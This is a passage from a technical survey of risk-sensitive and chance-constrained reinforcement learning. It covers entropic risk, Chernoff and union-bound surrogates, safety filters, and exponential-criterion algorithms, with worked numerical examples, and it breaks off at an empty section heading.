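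### Robustness to changed probabilities

There is another argument for the entropic risk, which concerns errors in the model of the environment. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a known duality result which, for costs, states that

Ent_β(C) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − KL(Q, P)/β }.

Here P is the distribution of trajectories under the policy and Q is any alternative distribution. An imaginary adversary thus changes the probabilities to maximize the mean cost minus a penalty for the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one, and the entropic risk is this maximum. A larger β lowers the penalty for a given change. In the running example at β = 0.5, the adversary's best choice raises the probability of the high-cost run from 1% to 60%. The mean cost becomes 6.0 and the penalty is 4.19, which leaves the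 entropic risk of 1.81.

If the policy runs in an environment whose trajectory distribution Q has a KL divergence of at most ε from P, its mean cost there is therefore at most Ent_β(C) + ε/β. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound in the example is 1.81 + 0.2 = 2.01. The original mean of 0.1 alone would not give such a bound. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent performed markedly worse on the new lengths, and the risk-sensitive agent was more robust. However, the bound does not cover hazards that never occur under P, because the KL divergence is infinite if they have any probability under Q.

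Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, apply the exponential to uncertainty about the model. They maximise expected return subject to an entropic-risk constraint, where the random quantity in the exponent is the policy's mean return under a model drawn from a Bayesian posterior. In their pole-balancing task the dynamics are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is about the model. Their method cut the variance of returns by more than half compared with the risk-neutral method and kept the mean return close to it, while a method that penalised only randomness within runs did not reduce the variance. But averaging over runs before taking the exponential removes the variation between runs of the same model, so a policy can satisfy this constraint even if many individual runs go badly.

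### The Chernoff surrogate

Keeping the entropic risk at or below d does not by itself limit how often violations occur. With β = 1 and d = 5, a policy that incurs a cost of 5.01 in 98% of runs and zero in the rest has an entropic risk of 4.99, just under the limit. To bound the violation probability, the designer has to set the risk limit below d.

The function exp(β(C − d)) is greater than 1 when C exceeds d and positive everywhere else, so it is never below the indicator of a violation. Taking expectations gives the Chernoff bound:

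P(C > d) ≤ E[exp(β(C − d))] = exp(β(Ent_β(C) − d)).

The right-hand side is at most δ exactly when

Ent_β(C) ≤ d − log(1/δ)/β.

This is the Chernoff surrogate, and it is conservative for every β. The term log(1/δ)/β is a safety margin. Without it, the bound on the probability that C reaches d is 1, but the constraint still limits large overshoots. If Ent_β(C) ≤ d, the probability that C reaches d + x is at most exp(−βx). At β = 1, for example, the probability that a run exceeds the limit by 3 or more is at most 5%.

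A small β requires a large margin. When costs are non-negative, so is their entropic risk, and no policy can satisfy the surrogate unless β is at least log(1/δ)/d. With a limit of d = 5, this minimum is 0.60 for δ = 0.05 and 1.38 for δ = 0.001. As β grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, but the entropic risk rises towards the maximum cost and the surrogate approaches the worst-case constraint. A useful value of β lies between these extremes and depends on the policy's cost distribution.

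For the policy in the running example, the Chernoff bound on the violation probability is 0.99 · exp(−5β) + 0.01 · exp(5β). It is smallest at β = log(99)/10, about 0.46, where it equals 19.9%, compared with a true probability of 1%. At this β, the bound weights each run that costs 10 as almost ten violations and each run that costs nothing as a tenth of a violation. Raising β reduces the weight on runs that cost nothing but increases the weight on runs that cost 10.

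The bound is closer to the true probability when costs rarely go far beyond the limit. If C has a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, its entropic risk is exactly 2 + β/2. The best β for a limit of 5 is then 3, which gives a bound of exp(−4.5), or 1.1%. This is still about eight times the true probability of 0.13%.

### Why the best β still does not give the probability

A designer can choose the best β for each policy instead of fixing it in advance. The surrogate then becomes a limit on the entropic value at risk (EVaR), the smallest value of Ent_β(C) + log(1/δ)/β over all β > 0. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) compares EVaR with the ordinary value at risk (VaR), the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most δ. Requiring VaR to be at most d is the same as the violation-probability constraint.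 For every cost distribution, VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. In the running example with δ = 0.05, they are 0, 2 and 7.7. At a limit of d = 5, the policy therefore fails even the best exponential bound, although its violation probability is only a fifth of δ.

The mismatch remains if the designer may also choose a different limit for the entropic risk. Consider two policies, again with a cost limit of 5:

- Policy A costs 20 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise.
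- Policy B costs 6 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise.

If δ = 0.015, A satisfies the violation-probability constraint and B does not. But A has a higher entropic risk than B for every β > 0. A's average of exp(βC) exceeds B's by 0.01 · (1 + exp(20β) − 2 exp(6β)), which is positive because 1 + exp(20β) is at least 2 exp(10β), and this is greater than 2 exp(6β). B therefore meets every entropic-risk limit that A meets, so no choice of β and entropic-risk limit reproduces the original constraint. The mismatch arises because the exponential depends on how far a run exceeds the cost limit, while the violation probability depends only on whether the run exceeds it.

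This is an advantage in some applications. If the cost is damage in a collision, a designer may well prefer B, which fails more often but less severely. The objection applies when δ is the actual requirement, for example because a regulator has set a maximum failure rate.

Marthe and colleagues measured the resulting loss in a small inventory problem. A shop with room for ten items orders stock over ten periods and faces random demand. The aim is to minimise the probability that total reward is at or below a given threshold, which is a violation probability with the signs reversed. They found 20 policies that are optimal for the entropic risk at some value of β. The table gives failures per million runs for thresholds set at different shares of the best mean reward.

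| Threshold | Policy that maximises mean reward | Policy with the best Chernoff bound | Best of the 20 entropic-risk policies | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of best mean | 111 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| 33% of best mean | 424 | 118 | 84.0 | 8.2 |
| 50% of best mean | 5,730 | 3,280 | 3,260 | 785 |

At the lowest threshold, the policy chosen with the Chernoff bound failed about a fifth as often as the risk-neutral policy, but 37 times as often as the true optimum. Part of this difference comes from using the bound to choose β. When Marthe and colleagues instead calculated the failure probability of each of the 20 policies and chose the policy with the lowest, failures fell by almost half. The remaining factor of 20 comes from the kind of policy that the entropic risk produces. For a fixed β, the best policy needs only the current stock and the time, while the true optimum also depends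 on the reward earned so far. The gap was smaller at the higher thresholds, and Marthe and colleagues report that it can become insignificant in tasks with a clear goal and few rewards.

### A safety filter based on the entropic risk

*Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) applies the Chernoff bound at every step instead of once for the whole trajectory. The method starts with a policy trained for reward and adds a filter that changes the policy's actions when the next state could be dangerous. The true dynamics are unknown, but the method assumes a probability distribution over them, such as one learned from data.

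The filter relies on a second, backup policy trained only for safety, whose expected discounted cost from state x is V(x). The designer chooses a non-negative cost that is at least ĉ > 0 in every unsafe state. V(x) includes the immediate cost, so it is also at least ĉ in unsafe states, and the set {V ≤ ξ̄} contains only safe states for any threshold ξ̄ below ĉ. The cost can be an indicator of danger, but Lederer and colleagues recommend smoother functions, which give the learner informative gradients though they may shrink the set.

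If x⁺ is the random next state, the safety condition is

Ent_β(V(x⁺)) ≤ ξ for every x with V(x) ≤ ξ̄, where ξ < ξ̄.

The probability that the next state lies outside {V ≤ ξ̄} is then at most

δ = exp(β(ξ − ξ̄)).

The proof is the Chernoff argument with V(x⁺) in place of C and ξ̄ in place of d. The indicator of V(x⁺) > ξ̄ is at most exp(β(V(x⁺) − ξ̄)), whose expectation equals exp(β(Ent_β(V(x⁺)) − ξ̄)). Substituting the condition gives the bound δ. The formal proposition states the result for the smaller set {V ≤ ξ}, but the proof establishes it only for {V ≤ ξ̄}. This is still enough for safety, since the larger set contains no unsafe states.

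This δ applies to one step. Lederer and colleagues multiply the per-step probabilities to obtain at least (1 − δ)^K for K steps. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee falls to 37% after 100 steps. To guarantee 95% over 100 steps, δ has to be about 0.0005, which raises the required product β(ξ̄ − ξ) from 4.6 to 7.6. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the dynamics are drawn independently at each step. If the same unknown model applies throughout the run, as when a robot's mass is uncertain, errors at different steps have a common cause and the (1 − δ)^K bound may not hold.

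The small-β limit makes it possible to find a backup policy without optimising the entropic risk. The entropic risk tends to the mean as β → 0, so if the mean of V(x⁺) stays below ξ̄ by at least m from every state in the set, some positive β satisfies the safety condition. Lederer and colleagues prove that a policy trained in the ordinary way, by minimising expected cumulative cost, keeps the mean this low if some policy makes the cost decay fast enough and ĉ is large enough. In the simplest case, the decay condition is V(x) ≤ θc(x) with θ < 1/(1 − γ). The Bellman recursion then shows that the mean of V(x⁺) is at most (1 − 1/θ)/γ times V(x). For γ = 0.99 and θ = 20, this factor is 0.96, so the value shrinks by at least about 4% per step on average.

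The theorem guarantees a δ below 1, which may still be far too large. If V(x⁺) varies over a range of at most R, the bound on the gap between entropic risk and mean gives δ = exp(−2m²/R²) at the best β. When leaving the set is possible, m cannot exceed R, so this δ is never below exp(−2), or about 14%. Guaranteeing a smaller δ requires more information about the distribution, for instance that large jumps in V are rare.

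At each step, the filter selects the action closest to the one that the reward-trained policy proposes, subject to the safety condition. If the backup policy satisfies the condition for the chosen β and ξ, the filter has at least one option in every state of the set, namely the backup policy's action.

Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, and randomly varied its body mass. The reward favors speed, but the constraint forbids speeds above 2, so the backup policy learned to run backwards. The filter estimated the entropic risk from 100 sampled environments, and they tested each setting of β and ξ for 100 steps with three random seeds. Raising β or lowering ξ reduced the number of violations and the average reward. With a small β and a large ξ, the runner violated the constraint about as often as without the filter, but the reward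 was still clearly lower. Lederer and colleagues attribute the lower reward to smaller overshoots. They enforced the condition only through a fixed penalty, so that the runner could recover after a violation. The results therefore support the expected effect of β but do not test whether the violation rate stays below δ.

Raising β lowers δ exponentially when ξ is fixed, but it also raises the left side of the safety condition, so a designer cannot make δ as small as they like. Suppose that even the safest action leads to a next value of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and that ξ̄ = 5. With ξ = 2, the action satisfies the condition up to β ≈ 0.52, where δ is 0.21. To raise β to 0.76, the designer has to relax ξ to 4, and δ worsens to 0.47. From β ≈ 0.92, no ξ below 5 works and the filter has no permissible action. Lederer and colleagues describe such a controller as too phobic to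 act, a failure that control theorists call neurotic breakdown. The best guarantee in this example is δ ≈ 0.199, at β ≈ 0.46, half the value at which the filter fails.

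## Solving problems with an exponential cost constraint

To enforce a limit on entropic risk, an algorithm has to compute the average of exp(βC) for a policy and look for one that keeps this average low while earning reward. With no discounting and no separate reward, this is about as easy as minimising an expected cost. Discounting makes the best policy depend on time, and a separate reward makes it depend on the cost incurred so far. In neural networks, the exponentials can also exceed the largest number the computer can store.

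### The multiplicative Bellman equation

Consider a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and let Z(s) be the average of exp(β × remaining cost) from state s. Z also depends on the number of steps left, which the notation omits. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the factor for the current step comes outside the average once the agent has chosen an action:

Z(s, a) = exp(βc(s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′).

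The sum runs over next states, and Z = 1 at the end of the task. If the exponential cost is the only objective, the best action in each state is the one with the smallest Z(s, a), so an algorithm can work backwards from the last step. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the same equation in units of cost:

V(s, a) = c(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the mean over next states replaced by their entropic risk.

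Suppose that β = 0.5 and a robot can cross a room by a short or a long route. The short route costs 1 and leads with probability 0.1 to a state where the robot will certainly incur a further cost of 10. Otherwise there is no further cost. The two possible next states have Z = exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and Z = 1, so

Z(short) = exp(0.5) × (0.1 × 148.4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 25.95,

which corresponds to an entropic risk of log(25.95)/0.5, or about 6.5. The long route always costs 4, so its Z is exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and its entropic risk is 4. The robot should therefore take the long route, although the short one has a mean cost of only 2.

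### Discounting and time-dependent policies

With a discount factor γ, the cost after the first step is γC′, where C′ is the cost discounted back to the second step. Its exponential is exp(βγC′), so from the second step onwards the agent in effect has a risk parameter of βγ:

Z_β(s, a) = exp(βc(s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z_βγ(s′).

After t steps the effective parameter is βγ^t, so the agent becomes almost risk-neutral about distant costs. The optimal policy may therefore change over time even when the task has no end. Suppose the robot can meet the same choice of routes at any step, with the later cost of 10 already discounted to that step. The two routes have equal entropic risk when the effective parameter is about 0.25. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the parameter is 0.27 at step 6 and 0.24 at step 7. The robot should therefore take the long route up to step 6 and the short route from step 7,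 even though the room has not changed.

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, look for the best stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step. They build on a recursion from a 1975 paper by Evan Porteus. In terms of costs, it is

x(s, a) = exp(βc(s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) [min x(s′, a′)]^γ,

where the minimum is over next actions a′ and discounting enters as a power. If two candidate solutions differ by at most some amount on a logarithmic scale, applying the recursion reduces that amount by at least the factor γ. The recursion therefore has exactly one fixed point. In one of their examples, with γ = 0.9, a risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that loses 10 at every step forever. The ordinary Bellman equation values this action at 0.92 and a safe action that earns nothing at 0.83. At the fixed point,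 the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0.

A learner cannot estimate the logarithmic form from single transitions, because the logarithm of one sampled exponential is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the average. Thoppe and colleagues' first algorithm therefore keeps a running estimate of the average and updates it faster than the action values that depend on it. Their second algorithm updates x directly, and one transition gives an unbiased estimate because the average is outermost in the equation for x. They prove that both algorithms converge to the fixed point with probability one if the states and actions are finite and standard conditions on sampling and step sizes hold.

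They also claim that the fixed point equals the average exponential of the discounted total, and that the resulting policy is optimal for this criterion among stationary policies. Both claims fail when costs more than one step ahead are still uncertain once the next state is known. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, suppose an action leads two steps later to a cost of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The discounted cost is 0.25 or 0, so the true average exponential is (exp(2.5) + 1)/2 ≈ 6.59. The recursion gives (exp(5) + 1)/2 ≈ 74.7 one step before the cost and the square root of this, 8.64, at the start. An alternative with a certain immediate cost of 0.2 has a value of exp(2) ≈ 7.39 under both calculations. Minimizing the recursion's value therefore selects the certain cost, even though the gamble has the lower true average exponential.

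The fixed point describes a different criterion, which applies entropic risk at every step with the same parameter, βγ. Because the agent's risk aversion no longer fades with time, a stationary policy suffices. One half of the proof by Thoppe and colleagues holds, and it shows that a policy's fixed-point value is never below its true exponential cost. A limit on the fixed-point value is therefore a conservative surrogate for the same limit on the discounted exponential cost.

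### Adding a reward that is not exponential

Suppose now that the agent must maximise expected reward subject to Ent_β(C) ≤ d. For an expected-cost constraint, Lagrangian relaxation combines the two into a single reward, r − λc. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, point out that this no longer works. Translated from their setting to costs, one step of the Lagrangian is

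r + E[V_r(s′)] − λ(c + (1/β) log E[exp(βV_c(s′))]),

where V_r is the expected future reward and V_c the entropic risk of future cost. The reward term averages values over next states, while the cost term averages exponentials, so there is no single value function that an algorithm could pass back from one step to the previous one.

The best policy may also depend on earlier costs. Let β = 0.5, and suppose that a run begins with a cost of 0 or 4, with equal probability, and then reaches the same state in either case. In that state, a safe action has no reward or cost, and a risky action has reward 1 and cost 2. Taking the risky action after an initial cost of 0 raises the average of exp(βC) by 0.86. Taking it after an initial cost of 4 raises the average by 6.35, because the added cost multiplies a larger exponential by the same factor. If the limit allows an increase of only 0.86, a policy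 that uses the initial cost can get an expected reward of 0.5 by taking the risky action only after a cost of 0. A policy that uses only the current state must take the risky action with the same probability in both cases, so it can get no more than 0.12. Ghosh and Moharrami give another example in which the optimal policy depends on history.

The duality argument can also fail badly. In the earlier one-step problem, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, a risky action has reward 1 and cost 10, and the limit is 5. If the limit applies to entropic risk at β = 1, the best policy takes the risky action with probability (exp(5) − 1)/(exp(10) − 1), for a return of 0.0067. The Lagrangian at λ = 0.1 is 0.5 for both pure policies and lower for every mixture. No other λ gives a lower maximum, so the dual optimum is 0.5, about 75 times the best allowed return.

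The logarithm causes this gap. The constraint E[exp(βC)] ≤ exp(βd) permits the same policies, but its left side is linear in the probabilities of trajectories. In a finite problem where policies may randomise and remember the cost so far, averaging two policies' trajectory probabilities gives the trajectory probabilities of another policy. The argument that Paternain and colleagues made for expected costs then applies again, and the gap is zero under strict feasibility. In the one-step example, this version has the correct dual optimum of 0.0067. However, its optimal multiplier is only 0.000045, because it has to balance a reward of 1 against a cost of exp(10). This version also requires adding the cost so far to the state.

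### Approximate and fixed-point solutions for known models

Two papers from 2022 solve problems with an exponential cost constraint when the transition probabilities are known. Both also use an exponential objective and consider only policies that depend on the current state and time.

Kumar M, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, treat infinite discounted problems, with limits on both expected and exponential costs. They first prove that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets all the limits, and then approximate it by stopping the calculation after T steps. If no step costs more than c_max, the discounted cost after that point is at most c_max γ^T/(1 − γ). Omitting it can therefore change an exponential cost by at most the factor

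exp(βc_max γ^T/(1 − γ)).

For β = 1, c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.93 at T = 500 and 1.004 at T = 1,000.

Dividing the exponential limits by this factor, and similarly tightening the limits on expected cost, gives a stricter finite problem. Any policy that solves it also meets the original limits, whatever rule the agent follows after step T. As T grows, the solution comes within any chosen ε of the optimum, provided that every policy exactly at the limits has policies arbitrarily close to it that are strictly within them. This condition plays the role of strict feasibility, and Kumar M and colleagues concede that it may be hard to check. Multiplying the exponential limits by the factor, and loosening the limits on expected cost, gives a near-optimal policy that exceeds the original limits by at most ε.

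The finite problems can be very long, as the factors above indicate. Singh and Kavitha (2022), in *Fixed-point equations solving Risk-sensitive MDP with constraint*, note that an earlier linear program for such problems enlarges the state to handle the constraints, and its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. They avoid this growth by considering changes to one step of a policy at a time. For each state at step t they compute two numbers:

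- A forward factor, which is the average exponential of the cost so far, counting only runs that reach the state.
- A backward factor for each action, which is the average exponential of the cost from then on and follows the multiplicative Bellman equation.

The policy's exponential cost is the sum, over states and actions at step t, of the forward factor times the backward factor times the action's probability. In the example with an initial cost of 0 or 4, the shared state has a forward factor of 4.19, and the backward factors are 1 for the safe action and 2.72 for the risky one. The exponential cost is therefore 4.19 if the agent always takes the safe action and 11.40 if it always takes the risky one. If the rest of the policy stays fixed, the cost is linear in the action probabilities at step t.

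For any policy, Singh and Kavitha's linear program improves the rule at each step separately while holding the other steps' rules fixed. An optimal policy must solve its own linear program, because otherwise changing a single step would improve it. But suboptimal policies can also solve their own programs, just as a local search can stop at a poor stationary point. The algorithm moves the current policy partway towards its program's solution, sometimes restarts from a random policy, and keeps the best policy found.

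The algorithm's computing time grows only linearly with the horizon, and Singh and Kavitha used it to solve inventory problems with up to 1,000 decisions. The random restarts guarantee convergence to the optimum, but only because they eventually sample the whole space of policies, which could take extremely long in a large problem. The result for the local step assumes, among other things, that the optimal policy is the only solution of its linear program. Singh and Kavitha leave a proof that combines the two results to later work.

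### Learning with a capped multiplier

Ghosh and Moharrami handle an ordinary expected reward with an exponential constraint, and their agent has to learn the transition probabilities. They describe their result as the first to show that both the loss of reward and the constraint violation per episode shrink to zero in this setting. Their constraint requires the entropic value of a utility to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent to an upper limit on a cost. In terms of costs, their method starts from the identity

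Ent_β(C) = min over b of { b + (E[exp(β(C − b))] − 1)/β }.

The minimum occurs at b = Ent_β(C). The method treats b as a starting budget, includes the remaining budget in the state, and applies the exponential penalty once, at the end of the episode. For fixed b and λ, the Lagrangian is then an ordinary expected return, which value iteration can maximise.

In each episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts so far and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It computes the best policy for the current λ over a grid of budgets, chooses the best starting budget and runs the policy. Then it raises or lowers λ according to the estimated violation. Ghosh and Moharrami keep the logarithm, so they cannot use duality to show that λ stays bounded. They instead cap λ at ξ = K^(1/4), where K is the number of episodes.

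They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the optimal policy, and by the total violation. Let H be the number of steps per episode, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and G = (exp(βH) − 1)/β. With probability at least 1 − α, and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ (G + √(H⁴S²A log(1/α))) · K^(3/4),

violation ≤ G · √(H³S²A log(1/α)) · K^(3/4).

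The cap on λ explains the form of the second bound. The proof bounds the sum of regret and λ times the violation for every λ up to the cap. Regret is at least −HK because each episode's reward lies between 0 and H. Setting λ to the cap, K^(1/4), and dividing by it leaves a term of at most HK^(3/4) in the violation bound. A higher cap would shrink this term but increase others.

The bounds on both per-episode averages fall in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many episodes. The factor G is a bigger obstacle, since at β = 1 it is about 22,000 for 10-step episodes and nearly 500 million for 20-step episodes. Episodes under the limit can also offset episodes over it in the total violation, and Ghosh and Moharrami leave a stricter measure to future work. They also assume that some policy based on the state and remaining budget solves the reformulated problem. For expected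 costs, strict feasibility ensures that the corresponding assumption holds, but they do not derive a condition that would ensure it here.

They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with two actions, for 15,000 episodes. The table gives averages over the last 20 episodes, where β is the size of the risk parameter.

| Required entropic value of utility | β | Entropic value achieved | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
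| 2.2 | 0.0001 | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| 2.2 | 0.01 | 2.76 | 1.95 |
| 2.6 | 0.0001 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| 2.9 | 0.0001 | 2.80 | 1.88 |
| 2.9 | 0.01 | 2.78 | 1.92 |

In both cases, the agent met the threshold of 2.2 and missed the threshold of 2.9. Ghosh and Moharrami attribute the lower rewards at β = 0.01 to a smaller set of permissible policies, but at the threshold of 2.2 the agent exceeded the requirement by 0.56 and its reward was still 0.85 lower. If the total utility varies by at most 10, the entropic value at β = 0.01 is within 0.13 of the mean, so incomplete learning is a more likely explanation. With such small parameters, the constraint is close to an expected-cost constraint, so the experiment provides little evidence about strongly risk-averse constraints.

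### Avoiding exponential values in neural networks

Exponentials cause numerical problems in practice. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about exp(88.7), so a total cost of 100 overflows at β = 1. When returns are high and the agent is risk-averse, the exponentials are so close to zero that the gradients vanish.

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, address this problem for an agent that maximises the entropic value of its return, with no separate cost limit. The multiplicative Bellman equation is the same, with negative rewards as costs. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. The critic of Granados and Pacheco outputs a number Q that stands for Z = exp(Q). To train it, they minimise the squared difference between exp(Q) and exp(y), where y is β times the current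 cost plus the critic's output for the next state. The gradient of this error is proportional to

exp(Q) · (exp(Q) − exp(y)) · ∇Q = exp(Q + max(Q, y)) · f · ∇Q,

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the leading exponential can become extremely large or small. Before computing it, the algorithm subtracts a common value from the exponents of all samples in the training batch and clips the result to a fixed range. If Q = 200 and y = 199, for example, the original gradient contains exp(400), which overflows. After subtracting 400, the factor in front of ∇Q is 0.63.

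Subtracting a common value changes the length of the batch's gradient but not its direction. Clipping changes the relative weights of the samples, so rare and very costly outcomes may count for less than the exponential criterion requires. The actor follows the gradient of Q itself, so it needs no exponentials. Granados and Pacheco derive this update from a policy-gradient theorem for deterministic policies, using an approximation that lets the agent learn from old experience.

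On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the stabilised critic learned optimal policies at all four tested settings of the risk parameter (−1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, where negative values are risk-averse). A critic that directly represented exp(Q) succeeded at only one. Another experiment added random noise with mean zero to the reward in part of a simulated pendulum's range. The agent with the stabilised critic avoided the noisy region when trained to be risk-averse and sought it out when trained to be risk-seeking, and it kept a high return in both cases. An earlier exponential actor-critic by Noorani and colleagues became unstable and learned poor policies.

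Three robot tasks (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) had similar noisy regions. Over ten training runs each, the new method outperformed the earlier exponential actor-critic on all three. It was comparable to a method that penalises reward variance, and better on Ant, the most complex of the three. None of these tests had a limit to satisfy. They show that networks can learn an exponential criterion, but a constrained version would also have to adjust a multiplier while the critic is still learning. Granados and Pacheco caution that their measures may not stabilise every problem and that the risk parameter needs tuning for each task.

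### When the exponential cost equals the probability of survival

In all these methods, the designer has to choose β, and the entropic risk still differs from the violation probability. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) remove this difference when the agent has to stay in a safe set of states. They choose the per-step cost so that the exponential criterion equals the probability of staying safe.

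Let p_safe(s, a) be the probability that the next state is safe. The probability of moving to a particular safe state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = p_safe(s, a) · P*(s′ | s, a),

where P* is the original distribution conditioned on the next state being safe. The probability of surviving n steps is the sum of the probabilities of all safe paths of that length. Each path's probability is a product of such terms, so

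P(safe for n steps) = E*[Π p_safe(s_t, a_t)] = E*[exp(Σ log p_safe(s_t, a_t))],

where E* is the average over a process that moves according to P* and never leaves the safe set. This is an exponential criterion with log p_safe as the per-step term and a risk parameter of 1. It equals the survival probability for every n, and there is no need to let β tend to infinity.

As a check, suppose an agent in state 1 stays there with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.3 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.1. From state 2, it remains safe with probability 0.8. Direct calculation gives the probability of remaining safe for two steps as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78. In the conditioned process, the agent stays in state 1 with probability 2/3 and moves to state 2 with probability 1/3, so the formula gives 0.9 × (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8), which is also 0.78.

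For an endless task, Lin and colleagues maximise the long-run rate (1/n) log P(safe for n steps). This rate equals log Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between safe states. If Λ = 0.99, about 1% of the remaining runs fail at each step in the long run. The agent chooses a regular action to serve the task and an emergency action to protect itself. The emergency action must maximise the survival rate even against the worst regular action. The regular action then minimises the average task cost over only the runs that remain safe indefinitely.

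The safety updates use sampled transitions, so p_safe does not have to be known or estimated. A transition to an unsafe state contributes zero to the update, and a transition to a safe state contributes that state's value, so the average over samples is correct. The safety updates run on a faster timescale than the task-cost updates.

Lin and colleagues prove that the safety values converge with probability one under several assumptions:

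- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every combination keeps recurring during training.
- Under every policy, the agent can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set, and it does not do so in a fixed cycle.
- No action leads out of the safe set with certainty.
- The updates satisfy certain bounds on their size, which the theorem assumes and does not derive.

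If every safe state has an emergency action that prevents any unsafe move, the limiting policy stays safe forever with probability one and so satisfies the worst-case constraint. This guarantee does not cover exploration during training or the policy reached after finite training. If some risk is unavoidable, Λ is below 1 and every policy eventually fails. The method then minimizes the rate of failure, but it cannot accept risk up to a chosen δ in exchange for more reward.

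Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. The emergency action selected either a normal mode or a shield, which kept the agent in place whenever a move would lead to an unsafe cell. The shield lowered the chance of moving in the intended direction from 0.7 to 0.6. They based a second task on CarGoal from Safety Gymnasium, reducing a simulated car's surroundings to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They trained on 150,000 transitions in the grid and 300,000 in CarGoal, with 100 random seeds, and evaluated each policy without exploration for up to 60 decisions.

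The probability of a violation was exactly zero in both tasks, and the agent reached the goal with substantial probability. Two earlier methods for keeping an agent in a safe set, RCRL and RESPO, could take the same actions but violated the constraint often and reached the goal less often. The comparison is somewhat uneven because those methods optimise discounted objectives. The shield also makes the safety problem easy, since the agent only has to learn to use it where a move might be unsafe. CarGoal does not satisfy the assumption that every safe state can be reached from every other, so the convergence theorem does not cover it. Neither task tests a case where every available action carries some risk.

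## Smooth approximations of the probability of violation

A safety requirement is often a limit on the failure rate. A customer may accept one collision in a thousand trips, for example, which sets δ in the violation-probability constraint to 0.001. The requirement doesn't translate into a risk parameter β, because the failure rate at a given β depends on the policy's cost distribution. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) points out that a limit on the mean cost can leave roughly a 50% chance of exceeding that limit, whereas a designer can choose δ to suit the users and the task.

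### Limiting the rate of unsafe steps

Consider a run with steps 0 to T in which the agent has to stay in a safe set throughout. Paternain and colleagues replace this joint requirement with a limit on the average rate of unsafe steps,

u = (1/(T + 1)) Σ P(s_t is unsafe).

The union-bound surrogate keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, here (T + 1)u, at or below δ. A policy with u ≤ δ/(T + 1) therefore meets the true constraint. In the other direction, a run with a violation has at most T + 1 unsafe steps, so u never exceeds the violation probability. Together these give

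u ≤ δ/(T + 1) ⇒ P(any unsafe step) ≤ δ ⇒ u ≤ δ.

Paternain and colleagues impose the stricter condition on the left. They show that it can be satisfied if some policy stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ/(T + 1).

With 101 steps and δ = 10%, the surrogate allows at most 0.1/101, or 0.099%, of steps to be unsafe. Suppose a policy is unsafe at every step in 1% of its trajectories and safe in the rest. Its violation probability is 1%, a tenth of what the true constraint allows, but its rate of unsafe steps is also 1%, about ten times the surrogate's limit. If each bad trajectory had only one unsafe step, the rate would be 0.0099%, a tenth of the limit.

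The union bound is exact in that case, which suggests a way to avoid its conservatism. If the cost counts only the first unsafe step of each run, the expected total cost equals the violation probability. The state then needs one extra bit to record whether a violation has already occurred, unless a violation ends the run.

For tasks without a fixed end, Paternain and colleagues use a discounted rate and guarantee safety up to a chosen step T. The permitted rate becomes δγ^T(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 10%, this is 0.037%, less than half the rate permitted without discounting.

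### What the relaxation costs in return

The two-sided relation above also explains the bound by Chen and colleagues on the lost return, λ̂δT/(T + 1). Loosening the surrogate's limit from δ/(T + 1) to δ admits every policy that meets the true constraint, so the best return under the looser limit is at least the true optimum. This raises the limit by δT/(T + 1). When policies are unrestricted, the best return is a concave function of the limit, so each unit of loosening can add at most λ̂, the surrogate problem's optimal multiplier.

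Suppose the policy in the example takes a shortcut with return 1, and a completely safe route has return 0. The true constraint allows the agent to take the shortcut in every run, but the surrogate allows it in only 9.9% of runs, which lowers the average return by 0.90. The multiplier is 1/0.01 = 100 and the bound is 9.9, eleven times the actual loss. Chen and colleagues interpret λ̂ as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy. When the agent can behave safely without giving up much reward, λ̂ is small and the relaxation is nearly harmless.

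### Differentiating the joint probability

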